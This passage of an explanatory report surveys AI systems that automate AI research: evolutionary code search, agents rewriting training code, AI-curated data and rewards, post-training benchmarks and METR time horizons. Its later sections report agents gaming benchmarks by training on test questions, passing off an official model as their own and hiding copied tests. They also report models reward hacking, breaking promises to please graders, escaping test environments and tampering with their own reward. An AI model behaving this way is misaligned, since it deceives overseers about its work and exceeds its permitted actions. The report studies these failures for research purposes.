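4. The evaluator runs the new programs, rejects those that do not work correctly and scores the rest.
5. The best programs go into a database, and the loop returns to step 2.

This is an evolutionary search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the language model as supplying mutations, while the evaluator determines which programs survive. The model has learned from a great deal of existing code, so its changes are not random as biological mutations are. If the system kept only the top scorer, it could spend the whole search on small variations of one idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve also preserves variety, for example by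 evolving several separate populations or by considering a program's length and complexity as well as its score.

AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in Gemini. This made the kernel, the low-level routine that carries out that calculation on a chip, 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel therefore took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even a much larger speedup could not have saved more than about 5%. AlphaEvolve also made one version of FlashAttention, a widely used routine in Transformer models, up to 32.5% faster. A scheduling rule it found for Google's data centers recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, and had been in use for more than a year by May 2025.

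Gemini models generated the change that made Gemini faster to train, so this is a case of partial recursive self-improvement. But the feedback was weak, because a 1% saving in a 100-day training run brings the next model forward by only one day. The saving in staff time may matter more. Google DeepMind reports that optimizing a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

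The method also works without Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems.

### Agents that rewrite the training program

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released autoresearch, which gives a coding agent a small but complete program for training a language model. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a guide to the project, quotes his description of how the agent modifies the code, trains the model for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the change, and repeats. The agent can edit about 630 lines of code but not the file that prepares the data. A person guides it with a page of written instructions.

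Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together, the changes cut the training time of a larger but still small model by 11%. Shopify chief executive Tobias Lütke tried the same approach on company data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments overnight.

Some critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the older family of automated tuning methods that includes neural architecture search. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent could write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. The difference matters because, as *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out, agents that only adjust numbers within a fixed design would add little to what classical tools already do.

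A chart from one of Karpathy's runs, described in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* (Garry's List), partly supports the critics. The agent kept 15 changes out of 83 experiments, and many were adjustments to settings, such as a smaller batch of text per step, a longer slowdown at the end of training, and different learning rates. Some others changed how far back parts of the model could look in the text. An older tuning program could have found most of these changes, but someone would first have had to list the settings and the range of values to try, which the agent worked out from the code.

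Searching for new architectures is a harder test of whether agents can do more than tune existing models. The best-known example is ASI-Arch, which looked for better forms of linear attention. A standard Transformer compares each new piece of text with every earlier piece, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention condenses the earlier text into a fixed-size memory, so long texts take much less computation to process, but some detail is lost.

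In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe ASI-Arch, a system that uses three AI agents. The first proposes a design and writes its code, drawing on past results and a digest of about 100 human-written papers. The second trains and tests the design, and the third analyzes the outcome for the next round. The system ran 1,773 experiments and produced 105 designs that they call state of the art. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) cites the work under a bolder title, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, a reference to the program that beat the world's best Go players.

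The paper's figures do not justify that comparison. Its best design scored 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet, an existing form of linear attention, averaged over 14 benchmarks. That is nearly three times the 0.34-point gain of Mamba2, a strong human design, but both gains are small. The weakest of the five finalists beat DeltaNet by only 0.07 points. The finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed between 1.4 and 2 times as much memory. Xu and colleagues trained every design on the same amount of text. In the time the finalists took, DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text, which might have closed the gap.

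The ideas weren't especially new either. When Xu and colleagues had a language model trace where each part of the 105 best designs came from, it attributed 48.6% to the papers, 44.8% to lessons from earlier experiments and 6.6% to original ideas. They also report that the number of successful designs rose almost linearly with the number of experiments. But a design counted as successful if it beat a fixed standard, so a system producing many variations on one good design could produce the same trend. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends this kind of loop to training data and training algorithms, and its best architecture brought a gain of about the same size.

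More recent work fixes some of these weaknesses. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as signal filtering or dynamical systems. The agents shared their results but kept private notes, and a scheduling rule gave more turns to agents whose ideas had worked while still giving the others a chance. Every design got the same amount of computation, so slower designs trained on less text. The system rejected any design that took at least 1.2 times as long per step as the baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2), a 2026 descendant of DeltaNet.

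In 80 rounds the team trained and tested 63 designs. The best one adds a second, simpler memory to GDN2, and the agents found it partly by learning from a failure. One revision updated the original memory before the new one, which improved text prediction but made the model worse at finding facts in a passage. Another agent responded by reversing the order, which produced the winning design. This looks much more like research than adjusting settings. The agents did worse without their different backgrounds, their private notes or the scheduling rule, but Liu and colleagues compared only one run of each arrangement, so luck may explain part of the difference.

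### A repeated test on one small program

Systems are difficult to compare because each has a different task and starting point, but Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same test. The model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

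The company warns against reading 52x as a real-world training speedup, because the number depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup of a Gemini kernel is a better guide to how much improvement is left in code that experts have already worked on. The 4x figure is only what a person achieves in a working day, and someone with a month might get much further. Claude's progress on the same task is more informative than either number. In 11 months, it went from slightly below what a skilled person achieves in a day to far above it.

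### Does the gain survive on a large model?

A kernel that computes the same result faster is immediately useful in any model that runs it the same way. A new architecture or training setting may not help every model, because it changes what the model learns, and an improvement in a small model may shrink or disappear in a large one.

Testing a design in a larger model takes much more computation, because the computation in a training run grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. ASI-Arch explored designs using models of 20 million parameters, trained on one billion tokens (fragments of text), and tested its five finalists at 1.3 billion parameters and 15 billion tokens. Each final test therefore took almost 1,000 times as much computation as a first trial. The 1,773 first trials used about 10,000 GPU-hours, or less than six GPU-hours each. The whole project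 used about 20,000, so checking roughly 150 promising designs took about as many GPU-hours as finding them.

Training a hypothetical frontier model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 50,000 times as much computation as one of ASI-Arch's final tests, so nobody can try ideas one by one at that size. Karpathy, quoted by Kahn, expects labs to have swarms of agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". This is successive halving with larger models in place of longer runs. It has the same weakness, because an idea that helps only large models fails in the first round.

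Liu and colleagues provide an unusually clear before-and-after comparison, because they trained both their winning design and GDN2 at two sizes.

| Measure | GDN2, 150 million | New design, 150 million | GDN2, 1.3 billion | New design, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on WikiText (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Prediction error on LAMBADA (lower is better) | 54.74 | 52.33 | 11.22 | 11.04 |
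| Common-sense questions, % correct | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
| Finding planted facts in a text, % correct | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |

The new design still beat GDN2 at the larger size, but most of its advantages shrank. On WikiText, its error was 3.1% lower than GDN2's in the small model and 1.9% lower in the large one. On LAMBADA, the gap fell from 4.4% to 1.6%. Its lead at finding planted facts, the clearest success of the search, dropped from four percentage points to less than half a point, possibly because the larger GDN2 model had already overcome much of the weakness that the new design repaired. On common-sense questions, however, the new design went from slightly behind to almost two points ahead. Two sizes are too few to predict how it would perform in a model 100 times larger.

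Chance also inflates small-scale results. The best of 1,773 scores probably belongs to a design that is both good and lucky, and the luck does not carry over to the next test. Reusing the same benchmarks has a similar effect. ASI-Arch's finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used during the search, but by only 0.29 on six new ones.

The choice of score can also mislead a search. Liu and colleagues repeated their search with text prediction as the only goal, as autoresearch does. The resulting design was much better at predicting the LAMBADA texts but worse on every other measure they report, including common-sense questions and fact-finding. A faulty score is even more dangerous, because a design that accidentally lets the model see the words it is supposed to predict will score extremely well. Xu and colleagues therefore discarded any design whose training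 error was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, assuming the answers had leaked, though this rule would also discard a real breakthrough.

Large labs run into the same difficulty. Anthropic reports that its agents' solution to a more open-ended problem, how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

### What is routine now

Automated search is now an ordinary engineering tool wherever a computer can score the result quickly and reliably. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a one-year update on the system, describes it as a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips. The system also took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models, a much bigger gain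 than the 1% on Gemini. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a preview of AlphaEvolve for Google's cloud customers and added in July 2026 that it had become generally available. On Epoch AI's scale of automation, kernel optimization of this kind is close to level 4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level request.

The search for new architectures has not reached that stage. ASI-Arch and the team of GPT-6 Astra agents both stopped at 1.3 billion parameters and improved on one existing family of designs. Frontier models still use the Transformer, which people invented in 2017. A lab may have adopted smaller AI-designed changes without announcing them, but neither project shows that automated search can find a replacement for the Transformer.

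Autoresearch also worked on only 630 lines of training code, and a frontier lab's code is orders of magnitude longer. Karpathy calls the remaining work "just engineering" and thinks human involvement will become optional. For now, people decide which results deserve an expensive test, and they usually define the score the system tries to improve. Defining the score can be the slowest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the unstated constraints on their problems and the scores that would guide the system to valid solutions.

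## How far can AI curate its own training data and design its own rewards?

Automated search needs a scoring rule, which people usually write. Training a language model requires far more judgements, such as which of the trillions of words on the web are worth learning from and which of the model's practice answers deserve a reward. No company employs enough people to make all these judgements by hand, so models now make a large share of those used to train other models.

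### Choosing what a model reads

Running a large language model over the whole web would cost too much, so labs have it score a sample of pages, train a cheaper classifier to imitate the scores, and run the classifier over everything. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes such a filter. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, rated about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The researchers trained a classifier on these ratings, ran it over 15 trillion tokens of web text, and kept the pages that scored at least 3, about 1.3 trillion tokens. Training on the filtered text raised test models' scores from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

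Human researchers still chose what to filter for. They prompted Llama to look for school-level knowledge, because otherwise it might have favoured highly technical pages such as the abstracts of research papers. MMLU and ARC are also exams, so part of the gain may come from filtering for the kind of knowledge they test.

A lab also has to decide how much web text, code, books and encyclopedia articles to combine. *DoReMi* (Xie, Pham and colleagues, 2023) uses small models to set the proportions. One small model is trained on an ordinary mix as a reference. A second is then trained while the method keeps raising the share of the sources on which the second model lags furthest behind the first. A source of pure noise gains little weight this way, because the reference cannot predict it either. The resulting mix raised the average accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters by 6.5 percentage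 points over the default mix, although the small models had only 280 million parameters.

Models can also write training text, not just select it. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had an existing model rewrite web pages in other styles, such as encyclopedia prose or questions and answers. Pretraining on the rewritten pages together with the originals reached the same quality about three times faster than pretraining on the originals alone. The facts came from the original pages, which makes this kind of synthetic data easier to trust than text a model writes from scratch.

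A training environment is harder to produce than a page of text, because it needs data, a working scoring program and a suitable level of difficulty. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, automated the work for one kind of task, in which an agent has to improve a small language model. Their software scanned three years of papers from seven conferences, plus an existing collection of tests, and an agent picked out 547 candidates that came with usable data. Agents then found each dataset, installed the programs it needed and checked that the scoring ran, which left 315 tasks. A last filter removed tasks with unstable scores and tasks on which a strong model did not outscore a weak one by at least 10 percentage points, leaving 281.

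Frontier models then attempted the tasks. Gao and colleagues kept 324 work sessions that had no cheating or obvious blunders and ended with a measurably better model. Fine-tuning the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on these sessions raised its score on PostTrainBench, a test of how well agents can post-train small models, from 13.08 to 29.95. This is a large gain from environments built by software, but Qwen was trained to copy the work of frontier models, so the experiment does not show that a model can improve itself in the same way.

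Filtering is less dependable when the aim is to remove a bad habit. Labs often post-train a model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training it on example answers, often written by another model (the teacher). Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that deleting the examples that display an unwanted trait works surprisingly poorly. They studied traits of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. For both of these traits, they found small sets of prompts where having a different teacher write the answers removed the trait, but dropping the prompts altogether did not. The remaining examples evidently still carried the trait, and nobody yet knows which features of the text are responsible, so labs can't train a classifier to filter them out.

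### When models learn from their own output

Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality and variety that occurs when each generation of a model learns only from the output of the previous one. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known. In a simple example, the first generation is *n* numbers drawn from a bell curve. Each later generation is *n* numbers drawn from a new bell curve, whose mean and spread are estimated from the previous generation. With the standard maximum-likelihood estimate, the expected variance is multiplied by (*n* − 1)/*n* each time. If *n* is 100, it falls to about 37% of its original value after 100 generations and below 1% after 500. Rare values disappear first, because when a sample contains none of them, the next generation doesn't learn to produce them. For a language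 model, the rare values are unusual facts, dialects and turns of phrase.

The model collapse result depends on discarding the old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data at every generation with adding new data to the old. In a linear regression, replacement makes the extra error grow in proportion to the number of generations. Accumulation multiplies the first generation's error by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays below 1.65 for any number of generations. Their experiments with language models showed the same contrast. Labs keep their human-written text, so collapse from replacing all the data does not threaten them.

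Checking the data also helps, because it adds information that the generating model did not have. If a program checks a million attempted solutions to mathematics problems and keeps only the correct ones, the next model trains on better solutions than the last model produced on average. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Model Collapse* that even an imperfect verifier can prevent collapse. Self-generated data is therefore most useful in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. For essays or advice, the only practical check is often another model, which may overlook the same errors as the generating model.

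### Turning preferences into a score

Most reinforcement learning for chatbots began with human comparisons. People find it hard to give an answer a mark out of ten consistently, but they can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to such choices, so that the difference between the scores *r* it gives to two answers matches how often people prefer one to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

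Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B in 8 of 10 comparisons, and B to a third answer, C, in 6 of 10. If the model starts with equal scores for A and B, it predicts a probability P of 0.5 that a rater prefers A. Each vote for A raises A's lead over B in proportion to 1 − P, and each vote for B lowers it in proportion to P. These changes cancel out when P is 0.8, because 8 × 0.2 equals 2 × 0.8. A then leads B by ln(8/2), or about 1.39. By the same calculation, B leads C by ln(6/4), or about 0.41. A therefore leads C by about 1.79, so even without any direct comparisons of A and C, the model predicts that people would prefer A about 86% of the time.

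The reward model is a neural network that processes text, so it can score answers that no person has seen. This lets a few hundred thousand human choices guide many millions of training steps, but it also introduces errors. For example, if the raters tended to prefer longer answers, the reward model may have learned to reward length.

AI has since taken over some of the comparisons. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles, called a constitution, and learns from the rewrites. The model then compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replace human ones in training a reward model for harmlessness. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, the constitution that Anthropic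 published in May 2023 drew on the UN's declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service, among other sources. The lecture stresses that a constitution is an input to the process that generates training data. It does not guarantee how the finished model will behave.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested how well AI feedback can replace human feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. On a summarization task, people preferred the model trained on AI comparisons to a baseline trained on neither 71% of the time, and the model trained on human comparisons 73% of the time. Human labels added almost nothing for a task like this, where the judging model can already predict fairly well what people like. But the judging model had learned this from human writing and earlier human feedback.

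### Rewards as code, checks and rubrics

A reward can also be a short program, and *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model can write one. GPT-4 read the code of a robot simulator and a description of a task, such as spinning a pen in a robot hand, and proposed a batch of reward functions. The system trained a robot controller with each one, then gave GPT-4 the results and asked for improved versions. Across 29 simulated environments, the resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks. However, a person had to provide a separate measure of success for comparing the rewards. GPT-4 wrote the step-by-step feedback that helps a controller learn, such as how much credit to give for moving the pen in the right direction.

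For mathematics and code, labs can skip the hints and reward only the right result. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, took this approach in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its R1-Zero model received a reward if its final answer matched the known one or its program passed the tests, and a further reward for using the required format. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek did not use a neural reward model for this run because it found that such models could be gamed in large-scale training.

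Most kinds of work have no answer key, so developers increasingly use rubrics, lists of specific criteria for a good answer. A medical rubric might award points for asking how long a symptom has lasted and deduct them for recommending a dangerous dose. A language model checks each criterion and adds up the score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training with rubrics improved results on HealthBench, a test of health advice, by up to about 30% in relative terms compared with training on a single overall mark from a model. Models can also draft the rubrics, but an answer gets no credit for meeting a criterion that the rubric leaves out.

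### Giving an agent the whole job

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can do all of this by itself. The agent gets a small pretrained model, a benchmark to improve on, internet access, and ten hours on one high-end GPU, but no training code or data. It may use any method except training on the test questions, changing the scoring program or submitting a different model. A full evaluation has 28 runs, one for each combination of four base models and seven benchmarks. The overall score gives more weight to benchmarks on which official post-training brings a smaller gain.

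In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a model's Python programming. It first tried to train the model on about 203,000 examples, but that attempt ran out of time with 38% of the training done. Claude cut the set to 20,000 examples and tried again, then supplied a missing configuration file and used the remaining time for a larger run. The trained model solved 37.3% of the problems, up from none, and using Claude cost $4.62.

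In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5%, and the versions post-trained by the companies that made them scored 51.1%. The agent's gain is less impressive because the base models reached 18.1% with just a few worked examples in the prompt and no training. Many of the base models' errors came from giving answers in the wrong format, and Rank and colleagues expected that fixing this alone would take agents to around 30%.

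Agents have since passed that point. Gao and colleagues measured an average of 36.36 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash across all four base models, though they gave their agents extra instructions and downloaded datasets. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on only one base model, where the agent closed about four-fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the official one.

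| Benchmark | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Official version |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 93.5 | 84.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.0 | 82.2 |
| Python programming (HumanEval) | 56.1 | 70.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.5 | 33.3 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 15.0 | 26.7 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 13.6 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average | 36.5 | 44.8 |

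The agent did best on function calling, where a model must write a correctly formed command for another program, and worst on creative writing. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 37.2 on creative writing with the same base model, so not all agents have this weakness.

In this comparison, the agents have an easier task because they produce a separate model for each benchmark, while a company has to make one model that is good at everything, including conversation, many languages and safety. But the agents get only ten GPU-hours, while official post-training can take thousands. The results suggest that agents can now do focused post-training on small models, but PostTrainBench has not tested whether they can make a good general assistant.

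Agents may already outperform people on narrow problems with a clear measure of success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried again. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, but the agents' best methods did better. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. Because the agents could test many attempts against the score and the comparison uses their best, the result is stronger evidence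 for the value of many quick attempts than for the quality of a typical idea.

### How the agents cheated

Rank and colleagues used a language model to audit the runs, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score. In an extended evaluation, it flagged five agents a total of 23 times for training on test material. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science benchmark, repeated them ten times, and stated in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the official model as its own work. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and also the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. In one case it renamed functions in copied test problems, which made the copying harder to see.

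Some violations look more like forgetting than deceit. Early in one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it was not allowed to generate training data with an OpenAI account it had been given for scoring. Nearly five hours and several failures later, it did so anyway, probably because the rule was no longer in its context window. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no flags, so a high score does not require cheating.

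The cheating also makes the results harder to interpret. In one of the best-known wins on PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a model to score 89% on function calling, while Google's official version of the same model scored 67%. The same agent repeatedly trained on test questions from the function-calling benchmark. The 89% presumably comes from a clean run, because a flagged run would have lost its score, but the auditing model can miss cheating.

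### When the score becomes the target

*Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes reward hacking as a model learning to get its reward in a way its trainers did not intend. The training process doesn't distinguish this from success, because it uses only the score.

Even without outright cheating, pushing hard on an imperfect score eventually does harm. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as the true standard, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and then selected answers according to the smaller ones. When they picked the best of many answers, the true quality followed a curve of the form

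*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's, α reflects how useful the imitation is at first, and β how quickly it misleads. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, true quality peaks at *d* = 5 and is back where it started at *d* = 10, while the imitation's score keeps rising throughout. A person who watched only that score would see steady progress. An automated loop is in the same position unless it has a second, independent measure to tell it when to stop.

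Frontier labs encounter this problem in their largest training runs. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the task mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

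To test how much damage faulty environments can do, the company later trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. Its earlier version and several of Anthropic's public models did not go nearly as far in the same cyberattack simulations. This is good evidence that reward hacking can cause wider misbehaviour, though the company concentrated the bad environments on purpose. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues expect the problem to get harder to remove as models become smarter.

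A model that cheats on one task may have learned only a trick, but a reward-seeking model has learned the more general strategy of working out what its grader will reward and doing that. Ordinary tests can't detect this strategy, since the model behaves perfectly whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that sets the grader's preferences against the developers'. Two copies of a model are trained on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finished tasks while company leaders value honesty, and in the other, these preferences are reversed. If the copies' behaviour differs in line with what each was told the grader prefers, the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

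They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one test, the model could complete a programming task only by breaking an explicit promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. The late version had broken its promise at close to the higher rate before it saw any documents, so the main change was the fall to 9%. The model was capable of honesty, but its behavior depended on what it thought would score well. Across 14 programming tests, its tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, while its choices between other authorities changed little.

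The effect may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) made the same comparison on Olmo 3, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. Differences in the models or in the amount or variety of training could explain this.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research set out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

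To see why, suppose a lab has compute for 10,000 practice attempts. If it spreads them evenly over 10 environments, a habit that helps in only one of them has 1,000 chances to earn a reward. If it spreads them over 1,000 environments, that habit has 10 chances. Either way, working out how the grader scores attempts can help in all 10,000. A model may rarely reason this way at first, which holds the strategy back, but *Physics of RL* finds in a toy model that reward-seeking can still win from a lower starting probability if the training is diverse enough.

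Labs want many different environments because variety produces more general skills, and software such as the pipeline behind RSI-Dojo makes varied environments easier to build. If the theory is right, training on them also rewards models for paying attention to the grader, which is a drawback of automated environment building.

### Where people still have to judge

By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automated reviewers flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and the flags piled up. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the system, and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as reward hacks, broken tasks and wrong settings. Automating the creation of environments had increased the need for human review, and the shortage of review then delayed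 further work on them.

More human reviewers would not solve this entirely. Anthropic found that people had sometimes dismissed an automated monitor's correct warnings as false alarms, leaving faulty environments in training for longer. People are still needed to say what counts as cheating in a new kind of task, but they may not be the best judges of every flag.

Other judgements are harder to automate because no stable score exists. Gao and colleagues dropped tasks that a judging model scored differently on repeated attempts, which removes much of the open-ended work that people care about. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, and contrasted them with problems such as finding information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers. An automated researcher's mistakes on such a problem could go unnoticed because the people checking the work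 would not know the right answer either.

Someone also has to decide what kind of model to build. Since Claude 3, Anthropic has had an explicit stage for training a model's character. RLHF Book quotes the company as saying that this relies on researchers "closely checking how each trait changes the model's behavior". A benchmark can measure whether a model has become more cautious or more candid, but someone still has to choose how to balance the two.

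## Can AI run a research project from idea to conclusion?

For most of the agents described so far, people chose the question and defined the score. A research project also requires picking the question, deciding what evidence would answer it, and noticing when an approach has failed. Agents are now very good at carrying out experiments that someone else has specified. There is much less evidence about how well they decide what to study, and most of it is unfavourable.

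### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known measure of execution is the time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group calculates it. METR has more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and uses the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as each task's length. An AI agent makes six attempts at each task.

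Agents usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each agent's results. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the curve predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten to twenty. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. For a probability of 80%, (*t*/*h*)^β must equal 1/4. If β is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours therefore has an 80% horizon of 4 hours. If β is 0.5, its 80% horizon is only 1 hour.

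A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent with that horizon can't necessarily do every job that takes a person two days. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who lack the background knowledge of an experienced employee, and its tasks have clear criteria that a computer can check. Even on such tasks, an agent's results are uneven. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

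METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the latest doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

| Model | When | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
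| Claude Opus 3 | Early 2024 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Early 2025 | About 1.5 hours |
| o3 | Spring 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026 | About a working week |

The most recent values are the least certain. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The curve's midpoint is easy to locate when an agent passes some tasks and fails others of similar length. Once the agent passes nearly everything, the estimate depends on a few very long tasks, and METR often has to guess how long those would take a person. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, most of the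 original tasks took people eight hours or less, and the best agents could pass nearly all the tasks even in a larger set. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

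Outside analysts have found the trend more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the human timings used to calculate the horizons. An error in those timings as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

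The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent very different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. For the AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This easy stretch may explain some of the rapid growth after Claude Opus 3, but it doesn't explain the growth since early 2025, because those models were already past it.

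### Tests made from research work

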